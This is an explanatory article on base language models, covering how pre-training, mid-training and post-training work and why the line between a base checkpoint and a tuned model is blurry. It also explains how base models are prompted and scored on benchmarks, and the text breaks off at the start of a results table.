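# Base language models: what pre-training produces and why researchers need the checkpoints

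## What is a base model, and how is it made?

A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. To build a chatbot, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google first train a neural network on trillions of words to predict how a text continues, which produces a base model. They then train it further, on far less material, to answer requests. Researchers call the first phase pre-training and the second post-training. Someone who has only used ChatGPT or Claude has probably never seen a base model at work, because those products run the post-trained version.

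*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "base model" only for models that have gone through pre-training and no later phase. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) uses the same definition but counts mid-training as part of pre-training. Mid-training is a shorter phase at the end of pre-training that uses selected text such as mathematics and code. Most models released as "base" today have been through mid-training.

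### Predicting the next token

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. "Unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the chip maker AMD with a vocabulary of 128,896 entries.

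The network is a mathematical function that takes the text so far and outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes. Nearly all current models use a design called the Transformer, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions. For example, an earlier "river" can change how the network treats the word "bank" (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*).

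To produce text, a program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called sampling, and its randomness is why the same prompt can give different results. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. At zero, it always picks the most likely one.

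Training needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. For a text of N tokens, $x_1$ to $x_N$, the usual measure is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$ is the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next, having processed only the tokens before it. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the closer the probability is to 0, the more it adds. Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of France", with each word as one token and with invented probabilities:

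| Token that came next | Invented probability | −log p (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| is | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| capital | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| of | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The last column adds up to about 12.5, and dividing by six gives a loss of 2.09. More than half of the total comes from the first word, which could not have been predicted from the text. A training step calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, then makes those changes. If the step raises the probability of "France" from 0.80 to 0.95, that word's contribution to the total falls from 0.22 to 0.05.

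A network that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 128,896 would have a loss of about 11.8. Liu and colleagues' model ended pre-training with a loss of roughly 1.7, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 18% on average (a geometric mean) over a mixture of prose, code and mathematics.

The formula contains no term for truth or helpfulness. If the document had been a list of common mistakes and had ended in "Spain", the same step would have raised the probability of "Spain". Developers still use this objective because predicting text well requires a lot of other knowledge. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs the procedure for long multiplication to correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28.

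### The stages of training

Most developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, is an exception. It released its Olmo 3 models with the data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for each stage.

For pre-training, the team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering out spam, adult sites, garbled text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The team sorted these by topic and quality, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The final mix contained 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% were web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% computer code; most of the rest was mathematics. The team deliberately left chat transcripts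 and question-and-answer sets out of this stage. They reasoned that there is too little of this material to matter among trillions of tokens, and that it changes test scores so much that it would have made other data harder to compare. AMD's team, by contrast, included a set of instruction-style examples in pre-training.

Mid-training followed, on 100 billion tokens that were about one fifth mathematics and one fifth code. The data also included some questions and answers, instructions and worked reasoning. The smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion weights, then trained on another 50 billion tokens, including long documents, so that it could handle longer inputs. The result is Olmo 3 Base.

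Post-training starts from there, and for the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, it had three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses the loss given above on different text. Each example pairs a request with a good response, and a chat template, a set of special tokens, marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Chan and colleagues note that only the response tokens count towards the loss, so the model is trained to answer requests but not to write them. Olmo 3 Think was fine-tuned on about 2.27 million such examples, and other AI models wrote many of the responses.

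The next stage was preference training on 200,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same request. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to where it started. Ettinger and colleagues took the better responses from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the worse ones from a very small model of the same family. Training Olmo just to imitate more of the large model's responses had made its results worse, but training it on the contrast between better and worse responses still improved them.

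The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on 104,869 prompts. The model writes answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests. The algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If three of eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer scores 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. About a fifth of Olmo's prompts were general chat, graded by another language model, so "verifiable" is not entirely accurate for its version.

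| Stage | Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | 7.1 trillion tokens |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | about 100 billion tokens, in three variants |
| Long documents | 50 billion tokens | about 214 billion tokens |
| SFT | 2.27 million examples | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference training | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

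Some developers depart from the conventional order of training stages after SFT. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models, built at Swiss public institutions, that underwent reinforcement learning before preference training. The Olmo team also trained a variant, RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or preference training.

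Post-training uses far less text than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data of the whole Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the models trained on. That figure understates the computing post-training needs, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own long answers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, generating them took about five times as much computing as the learning itself. Even so, Ettinger and colleagues attribute over 90% of their computing to the base model. Of the 56 days that the larger model took, about 47 went into the base model and 9 into post-training.

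### One question, two kinds of model

Suppose someone gives a base model the text "What is the capital of Australia?" and nothing else. The continuations below are invented, but web pages contain plenty of each kind:

- "What is the capital of New Zealand? What is the capital of Fiji?"
- "I put Sydney and my teacher marked it wrong. Can anyone explain?"
- "The capital of Australia is Canberra."

The first continues the question as if it were a line from a quiz, the second as if it were the title of a forum thread, and only the third answers it. A post-trained model would almost always give the third, or something close to it, and then stop.

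Both models may contain the fact about Canberra equally well. The difference comes from what training rewarded. In the pre-training text, many kinds of text follow this question, and a network has to spread its probability over all of them to lower its loss. In the SFT data, a successful response always follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so a successful response becomes the most likely text after that marker. The post-trained model still predicts tokens.

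Chan and colleagues argue that even when a base model produces an answer, we should not assume it is an attempt at the right one. Textbooks print wrong answers in order to explain them, so a base model given "Question: ... Answer:" to continue might produce a wrong option and then a note on why it is wrong. That example is hypothetical, but they found such passages in the pre-training data of an earlier Olmo model, including a demonstration of a common mistake in applying supply and demand. This is good evidence that the pre-training objective does not single out correct answers. It does not show how often a base model goes wrong for this reason, and the mid-training data of recent models already contain many questions followed by correct answers.

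A base model can also serve as a rough assistant if the prompt makes a helpful answer the most likely next text. The traditional method, according to Marks and colleagues, is to write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model complete the assistant's turn. Some developers put helpful conversations before this dialogue, and in one case from 2021 they used fourteen.

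### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

In 2020, people mainly used large language models through prompts of this kind. OpenAI tested GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, by describing a task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples. Outside programmers with access used it in much the same way, and much of the skill was in writing a prompt that the wanted output would naturally continue.

OpenAI changed this in 2022 with InstructGPT. As Türkoğlu recounts, people first wrote model answers for supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked the model's outputs, a second network learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the second network scored highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which was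 more than a hundred times larger. For the largest version, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 units of computing and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3.

The comparison measured what about 40 mostly English-speaking labellers preferred, which is narrower than usefulness or accuracy. Even so, it settled which kind of model OpenAI would sell, and the base model became an intermediate product. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its paying customers in January 2022, and ChatGPT was already post-trained when it was released to the public that November.

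### Other uses of the words

"Foundation model" is a broader term, coined by Stanford researchers in 2021 for any model that learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. It covers image models as well as language models, and people apply it to finished assistants as readily as to base models. Documents often use both terms. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), for example, has "foundation model" in its title but deals only with base-model pre-training.

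Model pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can have a "base model" field. This can be misleading, because the field names whatever model the makers started from, and that model may already have had plenty of post-training. For example, according to the lineage in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), the immediate parent of the chat model Zephyr-7B-β is an SFT model, and only its grandparent, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model as defined at the start of this section. The European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* page uses the stricter sense, listing Olmo-3-1125-32B as the base model and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think as the "end model". Anyone who needs a true base model has to follow the chain of parents back to the model that started from random weights.

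## Where does pre-training end, and which checkpoint counts as the base?

A model can be traced back through its parent models to one training run, but that run can produce more than one base model. Developers save the weights many times during pre-training, and near the end they usually change the data, the learning rate and the length of the texts. They may use "base" for a checkpoint from before or after those changes. In January 2026, Arcee AI released one checkpoint of each kind from the same run, under different names.

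### Mid-training and annealing

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that "mid-training" has no standard definition. They use the term for a phase in which developers mix selected data, often including instructions, with general text, and which is longer than the fine-tuning that follows. If the phase uses no general text, they call it continued pre-training.

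Arcee's model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion weights and uses about 13 billion of them for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 17 trillion tokens.

Trinity Large's pre-training data came in three phases. Each successive phase had less general web text and more code, mathematics and science, and the later phases also used better documents within each category. According to Arcee AI's announcement post, *Trinity Large*, the phases had 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens. But according to the technical report, the 17 trillion tokens were drawn from a larger collection in the ratio 13:4:3, which would put the end of the first phase at about 11 trillion.

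The learning rate determines how far each training step moves the weights. The Trinity Large team raised it to its peak over the first 2,000 steps, held it there for much of the run, and then lowered it along a smooth curve to a tenth of the peak. Developers call this lowering annealing, after the slow cooling of hot metal. Large steps make fast progress early on, but they overshoot, so the weights keep jumping around a good setting. Smaller steps let the weights settle, and the loss falls further. For the two smaller Trinity models, the team lowered the rate to zero and then had to raise it again for the next stage. They stopped at a tenth with Trinity Large so that they could continue directly into the next stage.

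That next stage was context extension. Until then, the model had trained on stretches of 8,192 tokens, roughly the length of a long magazine article. The team now trained it on stretches of about 256,000 tokens, using a dataset of 117 billion tokens weighted towards long documents such as PDFs, textbooks and whole code repositories. The learning rate fell from a tenth of its peak to a twentieth during this stage. To test the model, they hid several similar items in a very long text and asked for one of them back. The model scored 0.994 out of 1 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at twice that length, a length it had never trained on.

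### Trinity Large's three checkpoints

| Checkpoint | When Arcee saved it | What Arcee recommends it for |
|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | After 10 trillion tokens, before annealing | Studying what pre-training alone produces; probing and ablation experiments |
| Base | After all 17 trillion tokens, annealing and context extension | A starting point for fine-tuning |
| Preview | After light supervised fine-tuning and a short stage of reinforcement learning | Chat, creative writing, role-play, coding agents |

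Arcee explained the extra name by saying that "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in." It wanted to give researchers a large checkpoint without any, from before chat formatting or RLHF. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the model's page on Hugging Face, also lists annealing among the things that usually keep researchers from seeing the raw result of pre-training. The page for the later checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, recommends it for fine-tuning because annealing typically improves the results.

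Base scores higher than TrueBase on most of these benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, TrueBase scores 48% and Base 65%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the scores are 80% and 91%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they are 78% and 83%. Both score 81% on WinoGrande, a common-sense test. The gains are largest in mathematics, which the later phases emphasised. But Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens and with a lower learning rate, so we can't tell from the scores how much each change contributed.

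Arcee's own documents are also inconsistent about whether Base was trained on instruction data. The Hugging Face page lists "Instruction data: None". But in the technical report, Sirovatka and colleagues write that they added FLAN, a large collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers, to the context-extension data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The report is probably right, since it is more detailed and includes a reason for the choice.

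TrueBase has probably trained on some AI-written questions and answers, even if Arcee gave it no instruction dataset as such. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, used language models to generate over 8 trillion tokens for the project, mostly by rewriting web pages, and one of its methods was to turn a page into questions and answers. The second and third phases of the full collection total only 7 trillion tokens, so if all the generated text went into the collection, more than a trillion tokens of it must have been in the first phase, where TrueBase's training data came from.

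### How assistant-like text gets into a base model

One way is for developers to add instruction data deliberately. The developers of Qwen2, a Chinese family of open models, list "high-quality multi-task instruction data" among their pre-training data, as a commenter points out on the LessWrong forum post *base llms refuse too*.

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, take this to its limit by replacing the whole pre-training corpus with instructions and answers. They turned about 21.5 million real queries from search engines, forums and chatbot logs into some 18 million templates by swapping the specifics for placeholders, as in "Compare and contrast (entity A) and (entity B)". A search model then finds templates that suit a given document. For a page about bread, it might pick the compare-and-contrast template, and a small language model would fill in "sourdough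 starter" and "commercial yeast". The same model writes the answer, at least 80% of which must be copied from the document. Another model grades each pair from 1 to 5, and the pipeline drops anything below 4. On average, about three pairs replace each document, and together they are no longer than the original.

FineInstructions trained models with 1.8 billion weights from scratch, some on the original documents and others on the same number of tokens of instruction pairs. With a corpus of 300 billion tokens, training on instruction pairs raised the score on MixEval, a mixture of question-answering benchmarks, from 24.0% to 33.0%. A language model judge preferred the answers of the model trained on instruction pairs 64% of the time. The method also beat earlier ways of rewriting documents as questions and answers. This comparison is more informative because those models had also trained on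 questions and answers.

The comparison with ordinary pre-training is harder to interpret. All the benchmarks test question answering, and the ordinary model was tested without instruction tuning. In practice it would be tuned, which might shrink the gap. Patel and colleagues also concede that ordinary pre-training probably gives better predictions of ordinary text, though they did not measure this. Their model may be a better starting point for an assistant but worse at predicting what people write.

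Another way is through mid-training data that contain reasoning written out step by step by other AI models, as Olmo 3's do.

The third way needs no decision by the developer. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people have been putting chatbot output on the web, and web crawls collect it. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured how much there is, using 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl between January 2019 and August 2026. Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. If a detector flags a share q of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones, the true share is

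$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

For example, if a detector flags 30% of pages, catches 80% of AI text and wrongly flags 5% of human text, the true share of AI text is (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or one third. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They estimated the false alarm rates from pages crawled before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

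They found AI-written or AI-edited text on about 24% of pages in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. That share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share of pages with such text was 27.5% on the least-linked sites, such as small-business sites, and 11.6% on the most-linked ones.

An earlier and stricter measurement gave much lower numbers. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) counted only sites that consist mainly of AI text. These made up 4.3% of a random sample from Common Crawl, rising to 10% among sites first crawled in 2024 or 2025.

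Neither figure measures the share of AI text in any model's training data. Developers discard most of what they crawl, and their filters could lower that share by removing AI text or raise it by favouring tidy explanatory prose. Most of the AI text is probably not conversation, but a model can still learn something about how chatbots write from a roofing company's AI-written page.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, searched training data for the stock sentences in which chatbots deny being conscious. She compared Pythia, a set of models whose corpus dates from before assistant transcripts were common, with OLMo 2, whose pre-training corpus includes such transcripts. The denials were almost absent from both pre-training corpora but frequent in the much smaller sets of example dialogues used for fine-tuning. So a corpus can contain assistant transcripts but very few examples of a particular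 assistant habit. Her count covers only one family of phrases and two corpora, and newer crawls contain much more AI text.

### Reinforcement learning before post-training

Some researchers have also moved reinforcement learning, normally the last step of post-training, into pre-training. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model write out its reasoning before predicting each token, and rewarded it when the prediction matched the real text. This turns any document into a set of problems with checkable answers. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematical texts, accuracy rose from 20.4% for the starting model's ordinary predictions to 23.8%. The method may deserve the name "pre-training" because it uses ordinary text, but the starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had already learned to reason during post-training, from the outputs of a larger reasoning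 model.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from an actual base model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and used a finer reward. For a thought $c_t$ written before token $x_t$, the reward is

$$r(c_t) = \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The first term is the log-probability the model gives to the real next token after writing the thought. The second comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own recent weights, predicting without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69, and if the thought makes the prediction worse, the reward is negative. Averaged over the data, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss compared with that second predictor. Training then makes the useful thoughts more likely. It does not apply the ordinary next-token loss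 at all.

After a billion tokens of this, the model averaged 36.0% on a set of mathematics and science tests, up from 30.3%. Ordinary training on the same tokens reached 30.9%. All three models then had identical post-training, and their ranking did not change: the specially trained model scored 42.5%, the ordinarily trained one 39.9%, and the starting model 39.3%. This is decent evidence that post-training alone would not have produced the whole gain, at least for a model this small.

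Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early in ordinary pre-training the usual reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can start. They trained a model with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K problems solved on the first try from about 2% to 18%. That figure comes from the runs that worked; some of the earliest runs failed to improve, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone did as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. In a chess experiment, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found limited gains when reinforcement learning started from weakly pre-trained checkpoints. The two results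 are compatible, since reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model already produces occasionally.

Bansal and colleagues use the term "pre-training data" for a mix that the Olmo team built for mid-training. A fifth of it is mathematics, and it includes FLAN, a collection of instruction data. Their checkpoint at 4 billion tokens is therefore already trained on instructions, although it is very early in its run. According to Arcee, TrueBase had not been trained on any instructions after 10 trillion tokens.

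### Four definitions of "base"

People may call a model "base" because of its training objective, its training data, the stage at which the developer saved it, or the developer's label. Whether the cases above count as base models depends on which of these criteria is used.

| Model | Only next-token loss? | No instruction data? | Before post-training? | Developer's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | Yes | Yes, according to Arcee, apart from probable question-and-answer rewrites | Yes | "TrueBase" |
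| Trinity-Large-Base | Yes | No | Yes | "Base" |
| FineInstructions model | Yes | No | Yes | Pre-trained |
| Any model after supervised fine-tuning only | Yes | No | No | Usually "instruct" or "chat" |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues' model | No | Doubtful: its web data were question-and-answer pairs | Yes | Pre-trained |
| Dong and colleagues' model | No | No | No | Pre-trained |

The training objective is a poor test of whether a checkpoint is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so a model fine-tuned only on chat would count as a base model. The test would also exclude Hatamizadeh and colleagues' model, which has had no conversational training beyond whatever was in its data.

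A definition by data comes closest to what researchers usually care about, but outsiders can rarely apply it. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria for disclosure about pre-training. Of the 27 whose developers had released the weights but little else, none met the criterion for breaking down the corpus by subject area, and none gave enough information for others to reproduce the data. For the other 14, outsiders can obtain or rebuild the data and search it for instructions. Researchers would also have to decide how much AI text to allow. If a quarter of web pages contain some, a rule that allows none would exclude almost any model trained on a recent crawl.

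Developers normally announce where post-training begins, which makes a checkpoint's stage easier to identify, but the boundary depends partly on what they choose to call each stage. For example, a team with a million instruction examples could mix them into the last weeks of mid-training and release the result as a base model, or train on them a week later and call that supervised fine-tuning. The weights might be much the same in either case.

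Model labels depend on how these questions are answered, and they add some confusion of their own. For example, Hugging Face lists TrueBase as the "base model" of Trinity-Large-Base.

Training stage is still the most practical basis for calling a checkpoint "base", since it matches how most developers use the word and people can usually check it. The stage alone is not enough, so anyone reporting an experiment on a base model should also give the number of training tokens, whether the developer had annealed the checkpoint, and what is known about instruction data.

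### Claims that depend on the checkpoint

Instruction data matter most for claims that a behaviour arises from pre-training on human text alone. If a base model like Trinity-Large-Base answers questions helpfully without any examples in its prompt, it could have learned this from the web at large or from FLAN's instruction data.

The LessWrong post reports that base models, including versions of Qwen 1.5 and Google's Gemma 2, sometimes refuse harmful requests, a behavior many people had attributed to post-training. One commenter suggested that this could happen without contamination, because assistants in ordinary text turn down harmful orders, so a model continuing a dialogue with an assistant should predict a refusal. The commenter who raised Qwen2's instruction data suggested instead that neither model had trained on plain, unfiltered web text. To decide between these explanations, researchers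 need a model whose training data are known to contain no chatbot refusals, because testing the Qwen and Gemma models more thoroughly can't settle the question.

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant can also understate what training on instructions contributes. If the base model already follows instructions fairly well because of its mid-training, some of that training took place before the first measurement. Reports that reinforcement learning works "directly on the base model" without supervised fine-tuning have the same problem. For Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints, the phrase means only that there was no separate fine-tuning stage, and the model could still have trained on examples of instructions and worked solutions earlier.

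Other claims remain sound. Comparing two checkpoints trained on the same instruction data can still isolate whatever else differs between them. Negative findings can even become stronger. If a base model cannot do something despite having trained on instruction data, the same model trained without those data probably could not do it either.

Researchers making positive claims currently have to choose between kinds of evidence. Pythia's corpus is public and largely free of chatbot text, but the models that Šekrst tested had at most 1.4 billion weights. TrueBase is nearly 300 times as large, but the only evidence that it was trained without instruction data is Arcee's statement.

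## How is a base model prompted and measured?

To get a checkpoint to do the task they want to measure, researchers write the start of a document that the answer would naturally continue.

### One task, three prompts

Suppose the task is to say where the Danube ends. The bare question "Where does the Danube end?" has the same weakness as the earlier one about Australia's capital: a base model may continue it without answering. A few-shot prompt makes the task clearer by putting worked examples first:

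```
River: Rhine
Ends in: the North Sea

River: Nile
Ends in: the Mediterranean Sea

River: Danube
Ends in:
```

Now "the Black Sea" is a much more likely continuation. The examples change only the text the model has to continue, not its weights. Researchers call this prompt two-shot because it has two examples, and the question alone zero-shot. Examples can have side effects. If both example rivers had flowed into the North Sea, the North Sea would probably become a more likely answer for the Danube too.

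A base model will usually continue past "the Black Sea" and start a new entry, perhaps for the Volga, so the program running it needs a stop sequence, a string such as "River:" that tells the program where to cut off the output. For a short factual answer, people normally set the temperature to zero. Longer text tends to get repetitive at that setting, so they raise the temperature and often add top-p sampling, which limits each choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.95.

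A chat template would put the Danube question in the user's turn and leave the assistant's turn open for the answer. A base model may never have been trained on the special tokens that mark these turns. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced "token-level gibberish" when they gave it chat-formatted prompts, so they had to use plain text beginning "Answer the following question" instead.

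Other base models cope with chat markers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tried four prompts on the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its scores on five mathematics tests:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 26.5% |
| Four worked examples | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek's R1 template, which describes an assistant that reasons before answering | 0.0% |

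The bare question worked best, probably because the model had trained on questions followed directly by answers. The Llama and DeepSeek base models were more likely to answer with the R1 template than without it. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. If researchers give every base model the same prompt, their results therefore depend partly on how well that prompt suits each model.

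### Scoring the options

An evaluator can also avoid generating text altogether. For a multiple-choice question, a program appends each option to the prompt, runs the network, and adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens:

$$S(c) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(c_i \mid \text{prompt}, c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the tokens of option $c$, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the score, so long options are at a disadvantage. A common correction divides the score by the number of tokens. With invented probabilities for two possible endings of the Danube entry:

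| Option | Token probabilities | S | S ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.30 |
| the Black Sea | 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 | −2.34 | −0.78 |

Vienna has a slightly higher raw score, but the Black Sea scores much higher after the correction. The correction can go too far, because it favors long options with predictable endings, and "Sea" is easy to predict after "Black". Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the option has when it follows a neutral phrase such as "Answer:", which removes the advantage of common words. The result can depend on which correction the evaluator picks.

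Researchers call this a cloze test because the model fills a gap. In the other common version, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the program compares only the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". The length of the options no longer affects the comparison, but the model has to connect each letter to its option.

Scoring answer options works on any base model and doesn't require a stop sequence or a search of the output for an answer. It can show that a model gives a right answer a higher probability than some wrong ones, but not that the model would ever generate it. It also requires access to the probabilities, which are unavailable for several commercial models. This is one reason *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test, uses generated answers.

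### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text, and it needs no task at all. It is a rescaling of the pre-training loss $L$:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L} \qquad\qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{N}{B} \cdot \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the text and $B$ is the number of bytes, which for English is roughly the number of characters. A loss of 1.7 gives a perplexity of about 5.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens.

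Perplexities are comparable only between models with the same tokenizer. Suppose model A has a loss of 1.7 with tokens that average 4.5 bytes, and model B has a loss of 1.5 with tokens that average 3.6 bytes. B has the lower perplexity, 4.5 against 5.5, but it makes more predictions to cover the same text. A is better in bits per byte, at 0.55 against 0.60.

Both measures average over everything in the text, so a model's score can improve because it predicts names and punctuation better, even if it is no better at reasoning. They also depend on which text the evaluator chooses and whether the model has trained on it. Bits per byte can also fail to predict how well a model will do after tuning.

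Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, used perplexity to test knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the options of nearly 89,000 multiple-choice questions as statements, and counted an answer as correct if the model being tested gave the true statement the lowest perplexity. They tested 95 base and tuned models this way, and also prompted them with the questions directly. With prompting, large models did much better than small ones, and tuned models reached good scores at smaller sizes than base models. With perplexity, scores rose only slowly with size, and tuning made little difference.

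Bondielli and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers, and changes the preferences themselves much less. That is plausible, but the statement test is so noisy that it could miss real gains in knowledge. Most models gave their two best-ranked statements almost the same perplexity, and a false statement can rank first because its wording is more common.

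### Generating an answer and finding it

For problems that need several steps, evaluators usually let the model write out a solution, and then a program extracts the final answer. This method is closest to how people use models, but it also tests whether the model puts its answer where the program looks. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) counted an answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, only if the whole response exactly matched the right option's label. Two tuned Phi-3 models scored 0.03% and 0.00%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so these scores reflect the models' formatting and are almost no evidence of what they know.

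A more lenient evaluation can use a second language model to extract the answer. This gives credit for many correct responses that a stricter evaluation would reject, but the second model may pick the wrong number from a long solution or an answer that the first model later revised.

### Does a base model's wrong answer count as an error?

Chan and colleagues argue that the difficulty is more basic than formatting, because a test should measure what training optimised. If a classifier trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones is bad at identifying the gender of older patients, we can't conclude that such classifiers have a gender bias, because nobody trained it for that task. They argue that the same applies to testing base models on reasoning, because even a valid conclusion is only a by-product of predicting likely text.

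The test used 13 base models and two kinds of prompt. One was "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," where "Sam made dinner" follows logically. The other replaced the middle sentence with "Sam made dinner", from which "Ann had lunch" does not follow. A model could complete both by finding the name that appears only once and copying it and the words after it. Across 7,600 prompts of each kind, most of the models nearly always gave the completion that this rule produces, whether or not it was valid.

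This is good evidence that a valid conclusion on such a simple prompt does not show logical reasoning. It is weaker evidence for a difference between base and post-trained models, because the experiment included only base models. Post-trained models might make the same mistake, as people often do.

If the argument is right, a base model may score low either because it lacks the ability or because it was continuing some other kind of document. Chan and colleagues call this the instruction-following confound. They also warn that biases and internal mechanisms found in base models may not carry over to tuned ones, and they recommend using tuned models to study reasoning.

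One reply is that many base models have already trained on instructions. Chan and colleagues accept this but answer that developers deliberately leave out faulty reasoning only in post-training. Another reply is that a model can infer what kind of document it is continuing from few-shot examples with correct answers. Chan and colleagues agree that this could work in principle, but object that the model may copy only the format of the examples or how often each answer appears. They also accept that base-model scores are useful for tracking a model during development, because those scores often correlate with scores after tuning.

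The argument works better against conclusions drawn from a base model's failures than against those drawn from its successes. If a base model regularly solves new problems that no shallow pattern could solve, it can do the necessary computation, whatever its training rewarded. Researchers need well-designed questions to rule out shallow patterns, but they need them just as much when testing tuned models.

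### When base models beat their tuned versions

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with their tuned versions. On GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, the base model won seven of the eight comparisons when the prompt contained no examples. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, it won six. Some of their results, in percent:

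| Model | GSM8K, no examples: base / tuned | GSM8K, 8 examples: base / tuned | MedCalc, no examples: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
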